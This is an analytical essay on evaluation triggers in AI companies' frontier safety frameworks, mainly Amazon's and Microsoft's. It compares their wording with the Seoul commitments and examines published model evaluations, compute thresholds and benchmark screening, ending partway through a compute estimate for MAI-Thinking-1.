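# Evaluation triggers in the safety frameworks of Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon

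## What a trigger is and what the Seoul commitments ask for

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and a few other companies build them. Many of these companies have published safety frameworks, which describe how a company will look for severe risks in its models, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a research non-profit that evaluates frontier models, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with a framework by December 2025.

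Most of the twelve frameworks work in a similar way. The company names capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which it must add safeguards, and tests its models against them. A trigger is the event or measurement that, under a framework, calls for a new risk assessment of a model. If the trigger is missing or vague, a company can keep relying on an old result after the model has changed.

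### Why a risk assessment goes stale

A risk assessment covers one model in one set-up with one group of users. Any of these can change after the testers finish. Before the first AI Safety Summit in 2023, the UK government told companies that new capabilities and risks can appear while they develop and deploy a model.

The most obvious change is a new training run. Developers measure a run's size in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it uses, and more compute usually brings more ability. A raw count doesn't reflect better methods, so Anthropic, for one, has used effective compute, which adjusts training compute for improvements in algorithms. If a new method reaches the same result with half the operations, a run of 10^25 operations with that method counts as 2 × 10^25 of effective compute.

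Post-training follows the main training run and includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer rewards good results. It changes the model's weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned, and can make the model more capable with little compute. Post-training may therefore never set off a trigger based only on the number of computing operations.

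Scaffolding is the software and tools around a model, such as code execution or a loop that lets it work through many steps as an agent. Adding it doesn't change the model's weights. Suppose a model can write a program that exploits a security flaw, but gets it right only one time in ten. In a plain chat window it has one try, and testers may reasonably conclude that it can't carry out the attack reliably. The developer then connects the same model to a computer where it can run its program, read the error message and try again. If each try had an independent one-in-ten chance, at least one of twenty tries would succeed about 88% of the time (1 − 0.9^20). The real figure could be lower, because models tend to repeat the same mistakes, or higher, because error messages help them correct those mistakes. Either way, the earlier test result no longer describes what the model can do for users.

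METR groups fine-tuning, prompt engineering and scaffolding together as "post-training enhancements", but an evaluation trigger that applies only to new weights covers fine-tuning and not scaffolding.

Finally, the developer can change who uses the model. It can open a model used only by its staff to the public, let customers fine-tune it, or release the weights for anyone to download. A model trained to refuse harmful requests may look safe in the company's own product, but a customer who can fine-tune it may be able to remove the refusals.

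Some changes happen outside the company, as when strangers find new jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) or other developers publish better scaffolds. OpenAI acknowledged this in its 2025 framework, where it treats any one-time test of a model's abilities as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". Few other developers went as far. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Seven of the twelve scored 10% or below on how post-training enhancements affect the assessment of a model. The scores measure what companies put in writing, so a company with a low score may still retest its models in practice, but outsiders could not hold it to doing so.

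### The four parts of a trigger

Two triggers can look alike and bind very differently. Louis Yiven Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, compared successive versions of the frameworks commitment by commitment. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, counts a commitment as materially changed if a revision alters its scope, its threshold or trigger, the actor, the strength of the obligation, what the company discloses, or the consequence. Applied to triggers, those distinctions reduce to four parts:

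1. Coverage: which models the rule applies to.
2. Event: what has to happen before the rule takes effect.
3. Assessment: what testing follows.
4. Decision and force: who judges that the event has occurred, and whether the company then must act or merely may.

A small wording change can narrow a framework's coverage. By late March 2025, Meta had replaced its framework file with a new one under the same version number. Zhu found that the new file dropped the words "match or" from the statement of scope, so the framework no longer applied to models that match the frontier, only to those that exceed it.

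Events differ mainly in whether an outsider can check them. Anyone can tell that six months have passed. Training compute and benchmark scores are measurable too, though often only the company has the figures. The company itself decides whether a change is "significant". METR finds some statement about the timing of evaluations in nine of the twelve frameworks, while Stelling and colleagues score seven of the twelve at 10% or below on evaluation frequency. The two counts are compatible because METR records whether a company addresses timing at all, while Stelling and colleagues look for a regular cadence.

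These passages are also unstable. Zhu examined 60 material changes to triggers and thresholds for which the company had published some account of its revision. In 60% of them, a reader could not tell from that account alone that the particular commitment had changed and in which direction. In 18%, the account did not even point to the right area of the framework. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, since language models did the first coding and all the reliability checks, and the checkers often disagreed about whether a company had fully or only partly announced a change.

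In-depth testing for dangerous abilities is slow and costly, so when a trigger occurs, several companies begin with a screening assessment, a cheaper test used to decide whether the model needs a full assessment. The full assessment then establishes whether the model has a dangerous ability and at what level. This arrangement is sensible, but if the screening benchmarks miss an ability, no further testing follows, however clearly the company has defined the trigger.

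The strength of a commitment depends largely on its verb. Zhu ranks "must", "will" and "commit to" at the top, along with plain present-tense statements of practice such as "we conduct evaluations". Below them come "intend to", "aim to" and "expect to", then "may", "could" and "consider", and finally "recommend" and "encourage". Counting the present tense as a firm promise is generous, since a company could reply that it was only describing its habits. A change to a weaker verb is easy to overlook. For example, Google DeepMind once wrote that it "will" update a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable, through further adversarial testing. It wrote in a later version that its safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary".

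A company that says it "will" test "as appropriate" uses the strongest verb but still decides for itself when testing is appropriate. Stelling and colleagues found "as appropriate" and "may consider" attached to actions as serious as pausing development, often with no clear statement of who has the final say.

### What the signatories promised in Seoul

Most of the frameworks exist, or at least were published when they were, because of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), lists sixteen signatories. Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France,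 Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI from China. On 7 February 2025, the government added four names to its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), bringing the total to twenty. MLex (2025), a news service that covers regulation, identified them as the chip designer NVIDIA, the American start-up Magic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI.

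Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Five companies, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had published by July 2024. The other seven frameworks in Zhu's collection date from 3 to 17 February 2025, and xAI's was a draft dated the day the summit opened. The remaining eight signatories missed the deadline or responded with something else. The December 2025 copy of METR's list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, still had no framework from 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute or Zhipu AI. METR notes that IBM had summarised its existing AI governance and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

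The commitments are voluntary and short. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, holds a copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). In the first of its eight numbered paragraphs, the signatories commit to assessing the risks of their frontier models and systems "across the AI lifecycle" and name particular moments for doing so. The table compares the wording with the four parts of a trigger.

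| Part | Seoul text | What each company settles for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models" | Where the line falls, and when an ageing model drops below it |
| Event | "before deploying that model or system, and, as appropriate, before and during training" | Whether an update counts as a deployment, and when training calls for a check |
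| Assessment | Should consider the model's capabilities, its context and how well safeguards work | Which tests to run and how deep to go |
| Decision and force | "Will", qualified by "as appropriate" for training | Whether the moment has come |

The set of models the commitments cover changes as the field advances. A model that led in 2024 may no longer match the most advanced models two years later, while thousands of customers still use it with better tools than it had at release. Read strictly, the commitments no longer apply to that model, although it could do at least as much harm as before.

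There is a fair case for the soft wording on training, because before a run begins there is no model to test and an assessment can only be a forecast. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) lists what a company could disclose about its plans in advance: the expected dates and compute of the run, a description of the training data, the expected level of capability, and how the company will monitor risks during training. The case weakens once training is under way, because testers can examine a partly trained model and a thief can steal it. METR points out that merely possessing a dangerous model carries risk if its weights are poorly secured. A company that tests only before release would learn of the danger after months of exposure.

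The Seoul commitments set no rule for when updated models must be reassessed. Their eight paragraphs don't mention new versions, fine-tuning, added tools or wider access, and they set no interval for repeat assessments. They can be read generously as covering updates, because the lifecycle they refer to continues after release and the second paragraph commits companies to monitoring how close a model or system comes to breaching a threshold. A model with a new scaffold is also arguably a new "system" that would need its own assessment before deployment. This generous reading is the better one, but it still gives companies no specific date or event by which they must reassess. A developer that assesses a model once before launch and then improves it for a year can claim to have kept to the wording.

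The gap weakens the strongest promise in the document, the signatories' commitment in the fourth paragraph not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below their thresholds. Only an assessment can show that a model has reached that point. If no event requires a new assessment after an update, nothing triggers the commitment to stop.

The signatories noted that their approaches may evolve and promised to be open about changes, "including their reasons, through public updates". They have kept this promise unevenly. Zhu found no published account of any of xAI's four revisions between February 2025 and June 2026.

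### Testing and publishing

A testing trigger determines when a company should examine a model, and a publishing trigger determines when it should release a report. Either can exist without the other, though companies often describe them in neighbouring sentences, which makes them easy to confuse. A company may retest a model every month and publish nothing, or publish a report with every release but fill it with results from an earlier version.

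The Seoul text ties testing to deployment but sets no date for publishing. In its seventh paragraph, the signatories promise public transparency about how they carry out the commitments, except where it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. They are also to share more sensitive details with "trusted actors", including their home governments, again "as appropriate". A company could satisfy the public transparency promise with a general statement about its methods, without ever releasing results for a particular model.

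The 2025 frameworks of Google DeepMind and xAI differed in how they treated the timing of evaluations and the disclosure of results. Google DeepMind described in some detail when it would assess a new model and its later versions, but Stelling and colleagues found no commitment to publish the results. It aimed only to inform government authorities if a model reached one of its critical levels and posed a material risk to public safety. Stelling and colleagues gave xAI's framework 75%, the joint top score, for public disclosure of risk assessments, but it is not on METR's list of frameworks that address the timing of evaluations. Both companies have since revised their frameworks.

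Rules that require publication are much easier to police than rules that require testing, because outsiders can see that a report is missing but usually cannot tell that a test was skipped. California's law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new or substantially modified model. But the summaries cover the assessments the developer carried out under its own framework, so if the framework did not call for a new assessment after the modification, there may be little new to summarise.

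## Amazon: assessment before release and before major updates

Amazon develops the Nova family of models and sells access to them through its cloud business. It published its Frontier Model Safety Framework for the Paris summit in February 2025. The framework covers three dangers and sets one capability threshold for each: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, offensive cyber operations, and the automation of AI research. A model reaches the CBRN threshold, for example, if its instruction would enable a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy such a weapon, beyond what public research and existing tools already allow.

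Amazon says its practice is to evaluate models "on an ongoing basis", including during training and before it deploys new frontier models. It also promises that it "will re-evaluate" models already on the market before "any major updates that could meaningfully enhance underlying capabilities".

The rule for a first release is the firmest. Amazon first states it in the present tense, then promises in the governance section that its frontier models "will be subject to" two named evaluations before deployment. The rule for updates also uses "will", and because it says "could", Amazon must test when a capability gain is possible rather than wait for proof of one. The rule for training is much looser. It sets no interval or amount of compute after which Amazon must test again, so a single check halfway through a run would arguably satisfy it.

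### From evaluation to launch decision

When a trigger occurs, Amazon runs a full assessment without a screening assessment first. The full assessment starts with a "maximal capability evaluation" to find the outer bounds of what the model can do in the three areas. Amazon expects that one test will rarely be enough, so it combines automated benchmarks, red teaming (experts trying to get harmful help from the model) and uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model.

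If a model exceeds a threshold, the team that ran the tests reports to the senior vice president for model development, the Chief Security Officer and legal counsel. Amazon then adds safeguards. Some, such as filters on prompts and answers, limit what users can get out of the model, and others protect the weights from theft. A "safeguards evaluation" follows to check whether they work. Senior leaders approve the safeguards and review the results as part of a "go/no-go decision". If the safeguards fall short, Amazon will not deploy the model until it has found better ones.

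The framework is inconsistent about when Amazon must evaluate safeguards. The governance section commits Amazon to both evaluations for every frontier model, but the mitigations section describes testing safeguards after a model has reached a threshold. On the narrower reading, Amazon would never have to test the safeguards of a model that falls just short of a threshold.

Amazon's response to a bad result is also limited. It tightens security around the weights and withholds the model from deployment, but does not commit to stopping training or preventing its own staff from using the model. These omissions matter most for the threshold on AI research, because a model that can automate such research could do so inside Amazon before any customer had access to it.

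### What the wording leaves to Amazon

Amazon never defines "frontier model", and it gives no compute or benchmark threshold for deciding which models its framework covers. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), which the OECD published that October, Amazon applies the framework to the Nova models as a family and gives its video, image and speech generators as examples of its frontier models. If the term is that broad, the framework calls for evaluations of many more models than the two whose results this section describes.

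The rule for updates covers only "major" updates that could "meaningfully" raise the model's abilities. Amazon defines neither word. A short round of post-training might count as minor if Amazon measures an update by its cost, but as major if it measures by effect. Amazon also has to judge whether an update could bring a meaningful gain before it runs the evaluation that would show one. This judgement serves as a screening assessment but isn't based on any test.

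The word "underlying" narrows the rule further. It most naturally refers to the model's own abilities, which would exclude scaffolding. Amazon could read the word more broadly, since better tools can bring out abilities the model already had, but it is not obliged to.

In the OECD report, Amazon wrote that it re-evaluates models before "major updates that could materially enhance model capabilities". This wording drops "underlying" from the framework's version, which if anything widens the rule, and replaces "meaningfully" with "materially". The same answer refers readers to the framework, so this is probably a paraphrase rather than an amendment. The change suggests that Amazon attaches no precise meaning to either adverb.

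Amazon's framework does not assign anyone to decide whether an update is major. It names the executives who must receive a report, but a report is required only after a test has exceeded a threshold. If a product team decides an update needs no test, it has nothing to report, and the people who would review a bad result may never learn of the decision.

No other event clearly triggers an evaluation. "Ongoing" implies repetition, but Amazon sets no date by which it must test a deployed model again. Its promise to revisit the framework at least once a year covers the document, not the models. After an incident such as a newly discovered jailbreak, Amazon promises "rapid remediation" of the fault, but the framework doesn't call for a new safeguards evaluation, even though a serious jailbreak might show that the last one was wrong.

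### The evaluations of Nova Premier and Nova 2.0 Lite

Amazon's responsible AI team has published two evaluations under the framework. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi et al., July 2025) assessed what was then Amazon's most capable model and compared it with its predecessor, Nova Pro.

In biology and chemistry, Nova Premier improved most over Nova Pro on laboratory procedure. Given 108 protocols that each contained an error, it picked the right correction 48% of the time, compared with 34% for Nova Pro. Nemesys Insights, an outside firm, then gave the model 120 biology prompts. The model answered 78 of them directly, including 44 that experts had said it definitely should not answer. Nemesys concluded from this small exploratory study that the model had an ability "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the threshold for biological weapons.

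The cyber tests used forty capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden string. Nova Premier had more security knowledge than Nova Pro but did not solve a larger share of the challenges. Amazon's own security staff also tried to get Nova Premier to write malware that evades detection and to find unknown flaws in open-source software, and judged the model within the threshold. For AI research, METR reviewed transcripts of the model's attempts at six machine-learning engineering tasks. Every solution either failed to run or performed clearly worse than the reference solution, and METR concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold.

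Some of these tests did not measure the model's maximal capability. In one hacking challenge, content filters stopped the model before it produced the final exploit, and the security staff based their verdict partly on filters cutting off the riskier conversations. METR noted that filters were also active in the simulated research scenarios and recommended repeating some of them with the safeguards off. Testing with filters on measures the model and its safeguards together, although the framework treats these as separate questions. The verdict on AI research probably stands, since the model failed the engineering tasks through ordinary bugs. The cyber result is less certain, because the tests don't show what the model could have done without filters.

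*Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli et al., January 2026) describes the next evaluation, which was larger and included an uplift study by Nemesys with nearly 800 participants. Nemesys placed the model below the overall CBRN threshold but found that it gave meaningful help with the technical side of planning a radiological attack. Amazon responded by strengthening its filters and monitoring, which the framework did not require for a model below the threshold. The model also scored 29% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, compared with 30% for Nova Premier and an average of 22.1% for expert virologists with internet access.

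For cyber risk, testers connected the model to realistic practice networks and tried it on its own, then with added context, then as an assistant to a human. They found marginal gains in cloud security and no breach of the threshold. METR again found that the model had not crossed the threshold for AI research, relying mainly on results that Amazon supplied. Amazon also gave METR information that put an upper limit on the time between the model's internal use and its public release. METR wrote that this, along with evidence that the testers had not badly underestimated the model, increased its confidence. The framework has no rule about that delay, so the review covered more than the framework requires.

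The capture-the-flag results show how much depends on the word "meaningfully". Of the forty challenges, Nova 2.0 Lite solved four without guidance and six with it, while Nova Pro and Nova Premier had each solved one without guidance and three with it. Krishna and colleagues describe this as a 7.5% improvement over earlier models. The gain is 7.5 percentage points in both settings, but it is also a quadrupling without guidance and a doubling with it. The numbers are small enough for luck to play a part. Amazon had to evaluate Nova 2.0 Lite anyway because it was a new model. If it had been an update to a deployed model, Amazon would have had to decide whether such a gain was likely and whether it was large enough to matter.

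Neither report gives the dates of the tests. The January 2026 report describes Nova 2.0 Lite as already generally available, so an outsider cannot confirm from that report alone that the tests came before the release, as the trigger requires. This doesn't mean that Amazon tested the model late, because Amazon promises only to publish information about its evaluations "in connection with the launch", in documents such as service cards, and a detailed report can follow.

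### "Every release" and Nova Act

Both reports contain the same sentence, according to which the framework requires "every release" to undergo risk assessment before deployment. The framework is narrower.

| Document | Before a release | Before an update |
|---|---|---|
| Framework, Amazon, February 2025 | "new frontier models" | "any major updates that could meaningfully enhance underlying capabilities" |
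| Nova Premier evaluation, Krishna and colleagues, July 2025 | "every release" | No separate rule |
| OECD report, Amazon, October 2025 | "new frontier models" | "major updates that could materially enhance model capabilities" |
| Nova 2.0 Lite evaluation, Krishna and colleagues, January 2026 | "every release" | No separate rule |

Taken literally, "every release" would remove most of the discretion in the framework, because minor updates are releases too and nobody would need to decide which updates are major. That would be a better rule, though an expensive one if each small update needed a study with hundreds of participants. More likely, the researchers were summarising loosely. Amazon makes its commitments in the framework, so a reader who relied on the reports would think the trigger stronger than it is.

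Nova Act, Amazon's service for building agents that operate software through its user interface, runs on a custom version of Nova 2.0 Lite. Krishna and colleagues call their Nova 2.0 Lite results "indicative" of the custom version too, but Amazon's framework has no category for models covered by another model's results. If the custom version is a new frontier model, it needs its own evaluations before deployment. If it is an update to Nova 2.0 Lite, it needs re-evaluation only when the change is major. Amazon may have judged the change minor, but the report contains no such finding and no explanation of how the two versions differ.

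The CBRN results are probably a fair guide to the adapted model, because adapting a model to operate software is unlikely to teach it much about pathogens or toxins. The cyber and research results are a weaker guide, because a model tuned to carry out long sequences of actions could do better at the multi-step tasks that Nova 2.0 Lite failed. A model needs to be able to do such tasks to complete an attack rather than just know about one.

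### After January 2026

California's law on frontier AI, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). Nearly four weeks later, Krishna and colleagues still cited Amazon's 2025 text. Amazon's first yearly review was due in February 2026, and it is unclear whether it led to a new version. The framework's front page has no date or version number. Amazon promised to update the text only "as necessary", so a review that changed nothing could pass without public notice. Unless Amazon has replaced the 2025 wording, it remains the trigger in force.

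After reviewing Nova Premier, METR advised Amazon to test it again periodically as its weights changed, which is more than the framework requires. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* that Amazon was retiring most of its flagship Nova models, including Premier, to concentrate on a single new one.

On 1 December 2026 Amazon (2026) introduced Ergo, which it describes as a "frontier open-weights model". That description means the 2025 text covers Ergo, so Amazon had to complete both evaluations before release and publish information about them in connection with the launch.

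The rule for updates fits Ergo badly because other people can now modify the model. Anyone can download the weights, and the licence permits users to fine-tune, modify and redistribute the model, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*. If a customer's fine-tuning makes the model more dangerous, the trigger doesn't apply because Amazon hasn't issued an update. The filters on prompts and answers, which Amazon calls a "first and last line of defense", protect only the copies that Amazon runs itself. The framework lists training that helps a model withstand malicious fine-tuning, but it has no separate test for models whose weights Amazon gives away. Before release, Amazon would therefore have to evaluate fine-tuned versions of Ergo with the filters off, since it cannot recall downloaded copies.

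## Microsoft: benchmark screening that leads to a full assessment

Unlike Amazon, Microsoft begins with a screening assessment. It tests a model on general benchmarks and runs the full assessment only if the model shows "frontier capabilities". This design appears in both the first version of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) and the current version (February 2026).

Microsoft tracks five dangers under its framework. It has defined four risk levels, from low to critical, for three of them: CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations, and advanced autonomy, which means completing expert-level work such as AI research without human help. Microsoft added loss of control and harmful manipulation in 2026 but is still researching how to test for them, so the full assessment has no risk levels for those two yet.

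### How a model reaches the full assessment

Microsoft screens a model if it is covered by a frontier AI law such as the EU AI Act, California's frontier law or New York's RAISE Act. It also screens any model, its own or another company's, that it has fine-tuned with more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Its other models, many of which it optimises for speed and efficiency, go through its general AI governance programme instead.

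The screening measures six general abilities: general reasoning, scientific and mathematical reasoning, reasoning over long inputs, spatial understanding, autonomy (including planning and tool use), and advanced software engineering. Microsoft treats these abilities, which are not dangerous in themselves, as precursors to dangerous ones because it assumes that a model with weak reasoning and planning would be of little use to someone building a weapon or attacking a power grid.

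The assumption is reasonable for a model that is weak across the board. It is less safe for a model with one dangerous speciality, such as one trained heavily on biology data. A benchmark for scientific reasoning would detect some of that knowledge, but probably not laboratory skill. Microsoft said in 2025, and again in almost the same words in 2026, that it intends to move the screening towards direct tests of the tracked dangers as those tests mature.

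A benchmark must meet three conditions to enter the screening suite. It must measure an advanced general ability rather than a commercial application such as predicting financial markets. It must have enough questions that random variation in a model's answers doesn't decide the result. It must also be unsaturated, which for Microsoft means that the best models typically score below 70%. The 70% figure is used only to choose benchmarks, and no set score triggers the full assessment.

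Microsoft screens at four points: during pre-training (the main training run), when pre-training ends, after post-training, and before deployment. It repeats the screening at least every six months to catch later gains, "including fine-tuning and tooling". "Tooling" clearly covers scaffolding, which Amazon's rule may not. The framework doesn't specify how hard testers must try to bring out a model's abilities during screening. It requires good prompts, tools and extra training only for the full assessment, so a model that needs good tools to show its full ability could look ordinary in the screening.

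If a model demonstrates frontier capabilities, Microsoft does a full assessment. Testers fine-tune the model, connect it to tools or run several copies together to find the most it can do in each dangerous area, assuming the resources of a realistic attacker. They may also consider factors outside the model, such as how much help people can already get from existing tools and openly available models. Microsoft then rates the model's risk in each area. It may deploy a model rated low or medium. If the rating is high or critical, it must add safeguards and test again until the rating falls to medium or below. The executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision. Unlike Amazon, Microsoft promises to pause development as well as deployment if no safeguard is good enough.

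Most commitments in Microsoft's framework are worded firmly. Models "will undergo" the repeat screening, and Microsoft "will conduct" repeat full assessments when its conditions are met. But the framework doesn't name anyone to decide whether a set of scores amounts to frontier capabilities, and the full assessment depends on that decision.

### The 2025 and 2026 versions compared

| Clause | February 2025 | February 2026 | Effect on coverage |
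|---|---|---|---|
| Models screened | Models that teams are optimising for frontier capabilities, or that Microsoft expects to have them | Models that frontier AI laws cover | Narrower for small, efficient models |
| Compute line | More than 10^26 FLOP in pre-training | Whatever the laws set; 10^25 in the EU | Wider |
| Fine-tuned models | No separate rule | Fine-tuning with more than a third of the base model's compute | Wider |
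| Screening times | During and after pre-training, before deployment, every six months | The same, plus after post-training | Slightly wider |
| "Frontier capabilities" | Defined | Undefined | Unclear |
| Repeat of the full assessment | At least every six months | On "material changes" to a deployed model's risk profile | Narrower |
| Dangers tracked | Three | Five, two of them without risk levels | Wider, so far mainly on paper |

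Microsoft briefly explains each of these edits in the 2026 version's change log. It says the update follows the EU's Code of Practice and the California and New York laws. It changed the scope to match "that of regulations" and the timing of repeat full assessments to match "emerging industry standards", which it doesn't identify.

The new scope lowers the compute threshold for most large models. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, while California's law starts at 10^26. A model that Microsoft trains with 4 × 10^25 FLOP and sells in Europe now automatically needs screening. In 2025 it would have needed screening only if Microsoft was aiming for, or expected, frontier capabilities. Both laws also count compute used in post-training, which the old rule did not.

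However, the old test covered models of any size. It depended on what Microsoft's teams intended, so outsiders couldn't check it, but it would have applied to a team that found a way to train a leading model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP. Under the 2026 wording, that team would not have to screen the model unless a law covered it for some other reason, such as the EU designating it individually.

This loss will matter more as better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute. Microsoft acknowledged the problem in 2025, when it called the link between compute and performance imperfect and promised to revisit its compute threshold. Legislators now in effect set that threshold. If the EU raises its own, fewer models will need screening, without any revision to Microsoft's framework or entry in the change log.

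### "Frontier capabilities" without a definition

In 2025 Microsoft defined frontier capabilities in a footnote as a significant jump beyond the existing frontier in one of the six abilities, or performance beyond the frontier in most of them. A model that equalled its best competitor in all six would not have qualified, although the Seoul commitments cover models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones.

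Microsoft dropped the footnote from the 2026 version but still uses the term to decide which models go to the full assessment. In ordinary English, a model that matches the frontier has frontier capabilities, so the deletion may have lowered the bar, which would be an improvement. But Microsoft could also apply the old bar or a higher one, and outsiders have nothing to check its decision against. The change log has no entry for the deletion, unless it falls under "other edits and additions for clarity and transparency". Zhu found many such gaps in companies' accounts of their revisions.

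A more basic problem with both versions is that the screening compares a model with its rivals, while the risk levels are fixed. For example, a model reaches the "high" level for cyber operations if it gives meaningful help to a low-to-medium skilled attacker planning a highly destructive attack. Once the leading models can do that, a model slightly behind them may be able to do it too, without standing out on a benchmark. Such a model adds little risk only if attackers can already misuse the better ones just as easily. If developers have heavily restricted the better models, an attacker could prefer a slightly weaker one with weaker safeguards.

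### Repeating the full assessment

The 2025 version committed Microsoft to repeating the full assessment at least every six months. Microsoft now repeats it only after "material changes" to a deployed model's risk profile. Its two examples of such changes are letting people fine-tune the model and significant fine-tuning that might affect the tracked dangers.

The new rule is reasonable in that a second full assessment of an unchanged model takes considerable resources and will often give the same answer, and the six-monthly screening continues. But repeating the full assessment at a fixed interval doesn't depend on anyone noticing a change or judging how important it is. It also catches developments outside the company, such as a new jailbreak or a better public scaffold. "Risk profile" is broad enough to include these developments, but both of Microsoft's examples concern fine-tuning. The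 screening is a poor substitute because it measures general ability, and a jailbreak or a small amount of specialist training may barely change a model's score on a maths benchmark.

The framework still sends "any model demonstrating frontier capabilities" to the full assessment, and a deployed model could demonstrate them again at each six-monthly screening. Read literally, this wording would bring back the old cycle for the strongest models. Microsoft seems not to have intended this, since its change log lists the new timing as a deliberate adjustment.

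Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) says the changes "do not reflect shifts in operational policy", which is hard to reconcile with the end of the requirement to repeat full assessments every six months. Microsoft may still repeat them that often, in which case the framework now requires less than the company does, or it may have stopped, in which case its policy has shifted. It is also possible that no model had yet been through a full assessment, so no repeat was ever due.

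Microsoft also reviews the framework itself less often, at least every twelve months instead of every six. But it now promises to publish material revisions within 30 days of adopting them, while the 2025 version promised publication only "where appropriate".

### The one-third rule in numbers

The European Commission's guidelines use the same one-third fraction to decide when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties. If Microsoft fine-tunes a model whose original training took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold for screening is one third of that, or 10^25 FLOP. A fine-tuning run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would require screening, and a run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP wouldn't.

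If the base model is a third-party frontier model whose compute is unknown, Microsoft sets the limit at a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24, so the run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP would require screening. This default is stricter than a third of the true figure whenever the base model took more than 10^25 FLOP. If it took 3 × 10^26, for example, the true limit would be 10^26, thirty times higher. Developers of leading closed models seldom publish their compute, so the default is cautious in the cases where it is most likely to apply.

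When Microsoft knows the figure, the rule becomes more lenient as the base model grows. A base model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP allows almost 10^26 FLOP of fine-tuning without screening, as much as the 2025 version permitted for an entire pre-training run. Far smaller fine-tuning runs could matter, especially if the training data focuses on one dangerous subject.

This gap matters more for other companies' models than for Microsoft's own large models, which need screening after post-training and every six months if a law covers them. The one-third rule may be the only part of the framework that applies to other companies' models.

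The rule also doesn't specify how to count compute. Three successive rounds of fine-tuning that each use 20% of the base model's compute add up to 60%, but no single round exceeds a third, and it is unclear whether to add them together. Reinforcement learning raises the question of whether to count the compute used to generate the model's attempts at each task, which is most of the total. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports that the company's largest reinforcement learning job used 4,864 chips, of which 4,096 generated attempts and 768 updated the model's weights. Counting only the chips that updated the weights would leave out more than 80% of the hardware.

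### Keeping the benchmarks below 70%

The 70% rule addresses a problem with screening. If the best models already score 97% on a test, a far better model can gain at most three points, so the screening would miss the jump it is meant to detect.

Models quickly pass 70% on benchmarks, though. Microsoft AI, the company's model-building division, compared its model with leading competitors on eight public tests of mathematics, science and coding. The best model listed scored above 70% on seven of them. Two of the seven were mathematics competitions from February 2026, and by June at least one model had passed 95% on each. The top score on the eighth, a set of difficult software engineering tasks called SWE-Bench Pro, was 58.6%. In a separate comparison, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not the strongest model available, scored 96% on a test of long inputs and 76% on a test of tool use.

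The framework doesn't list the benchmarks in Microsoft's screening suite, so these may not be the ones it uses. But they suggest that few popular benchmarks would qualify for long. Microsoft would have to replace much of its suite every year or so, and sometimes build tests itself. If it removed every saturated benchmark before finding a replacement, it could be left with no test for one of the six abilities.

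Frequently replacing benchmarks also makes it harder to track changes in a model's capabilities. If Microsoft screened a deployed model in January, improved it, and screened it again in July with new benchmarks, the two sets of scores wouldn't be comparable. To find out whether the improvements mattered, testers would have to run the January version on the July benchmarks too, which the framework doesn't require. They would also need rival models' scores on the new benchmarks to know where the frontier was, and a new benchmark may have few published results.

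The rule also leaves some leeway, because the best models need only "typically" score below 70% and there is no deadline for retiring a benchmark if their scores pass that limit after it joins the suite. A delay in retiring it would hide improvements, so Microsoft would send too few models to the full assessment.

### Looking for the framework in use: MAI-Thinking-1

The most useful test case is MAI-Thinking-1, which Microsoft AI trained from scratch and released in private preview on 2 June 2026. Microsoft AI's *Building a hill-climbing machine* calls it the company's flagship reasoning model.

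It isn't clear whether the framework covers the model. Microsoft AI trained the base model on 30 trillion tokens (pieces of text), then 3.55 trillion more in a second phase, and about 35 billion of its parameters are active for each token. Multiplying tokens by active parameters by six, a common rule of thumb, gives about 7 × 10^24 FLOP. The hardware figures give a similar estimate. About 8,200 chips, each capable of 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second, ran at roughly 20% of that speed for about 460 productive hours, which comes to 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP for the main phase alone.

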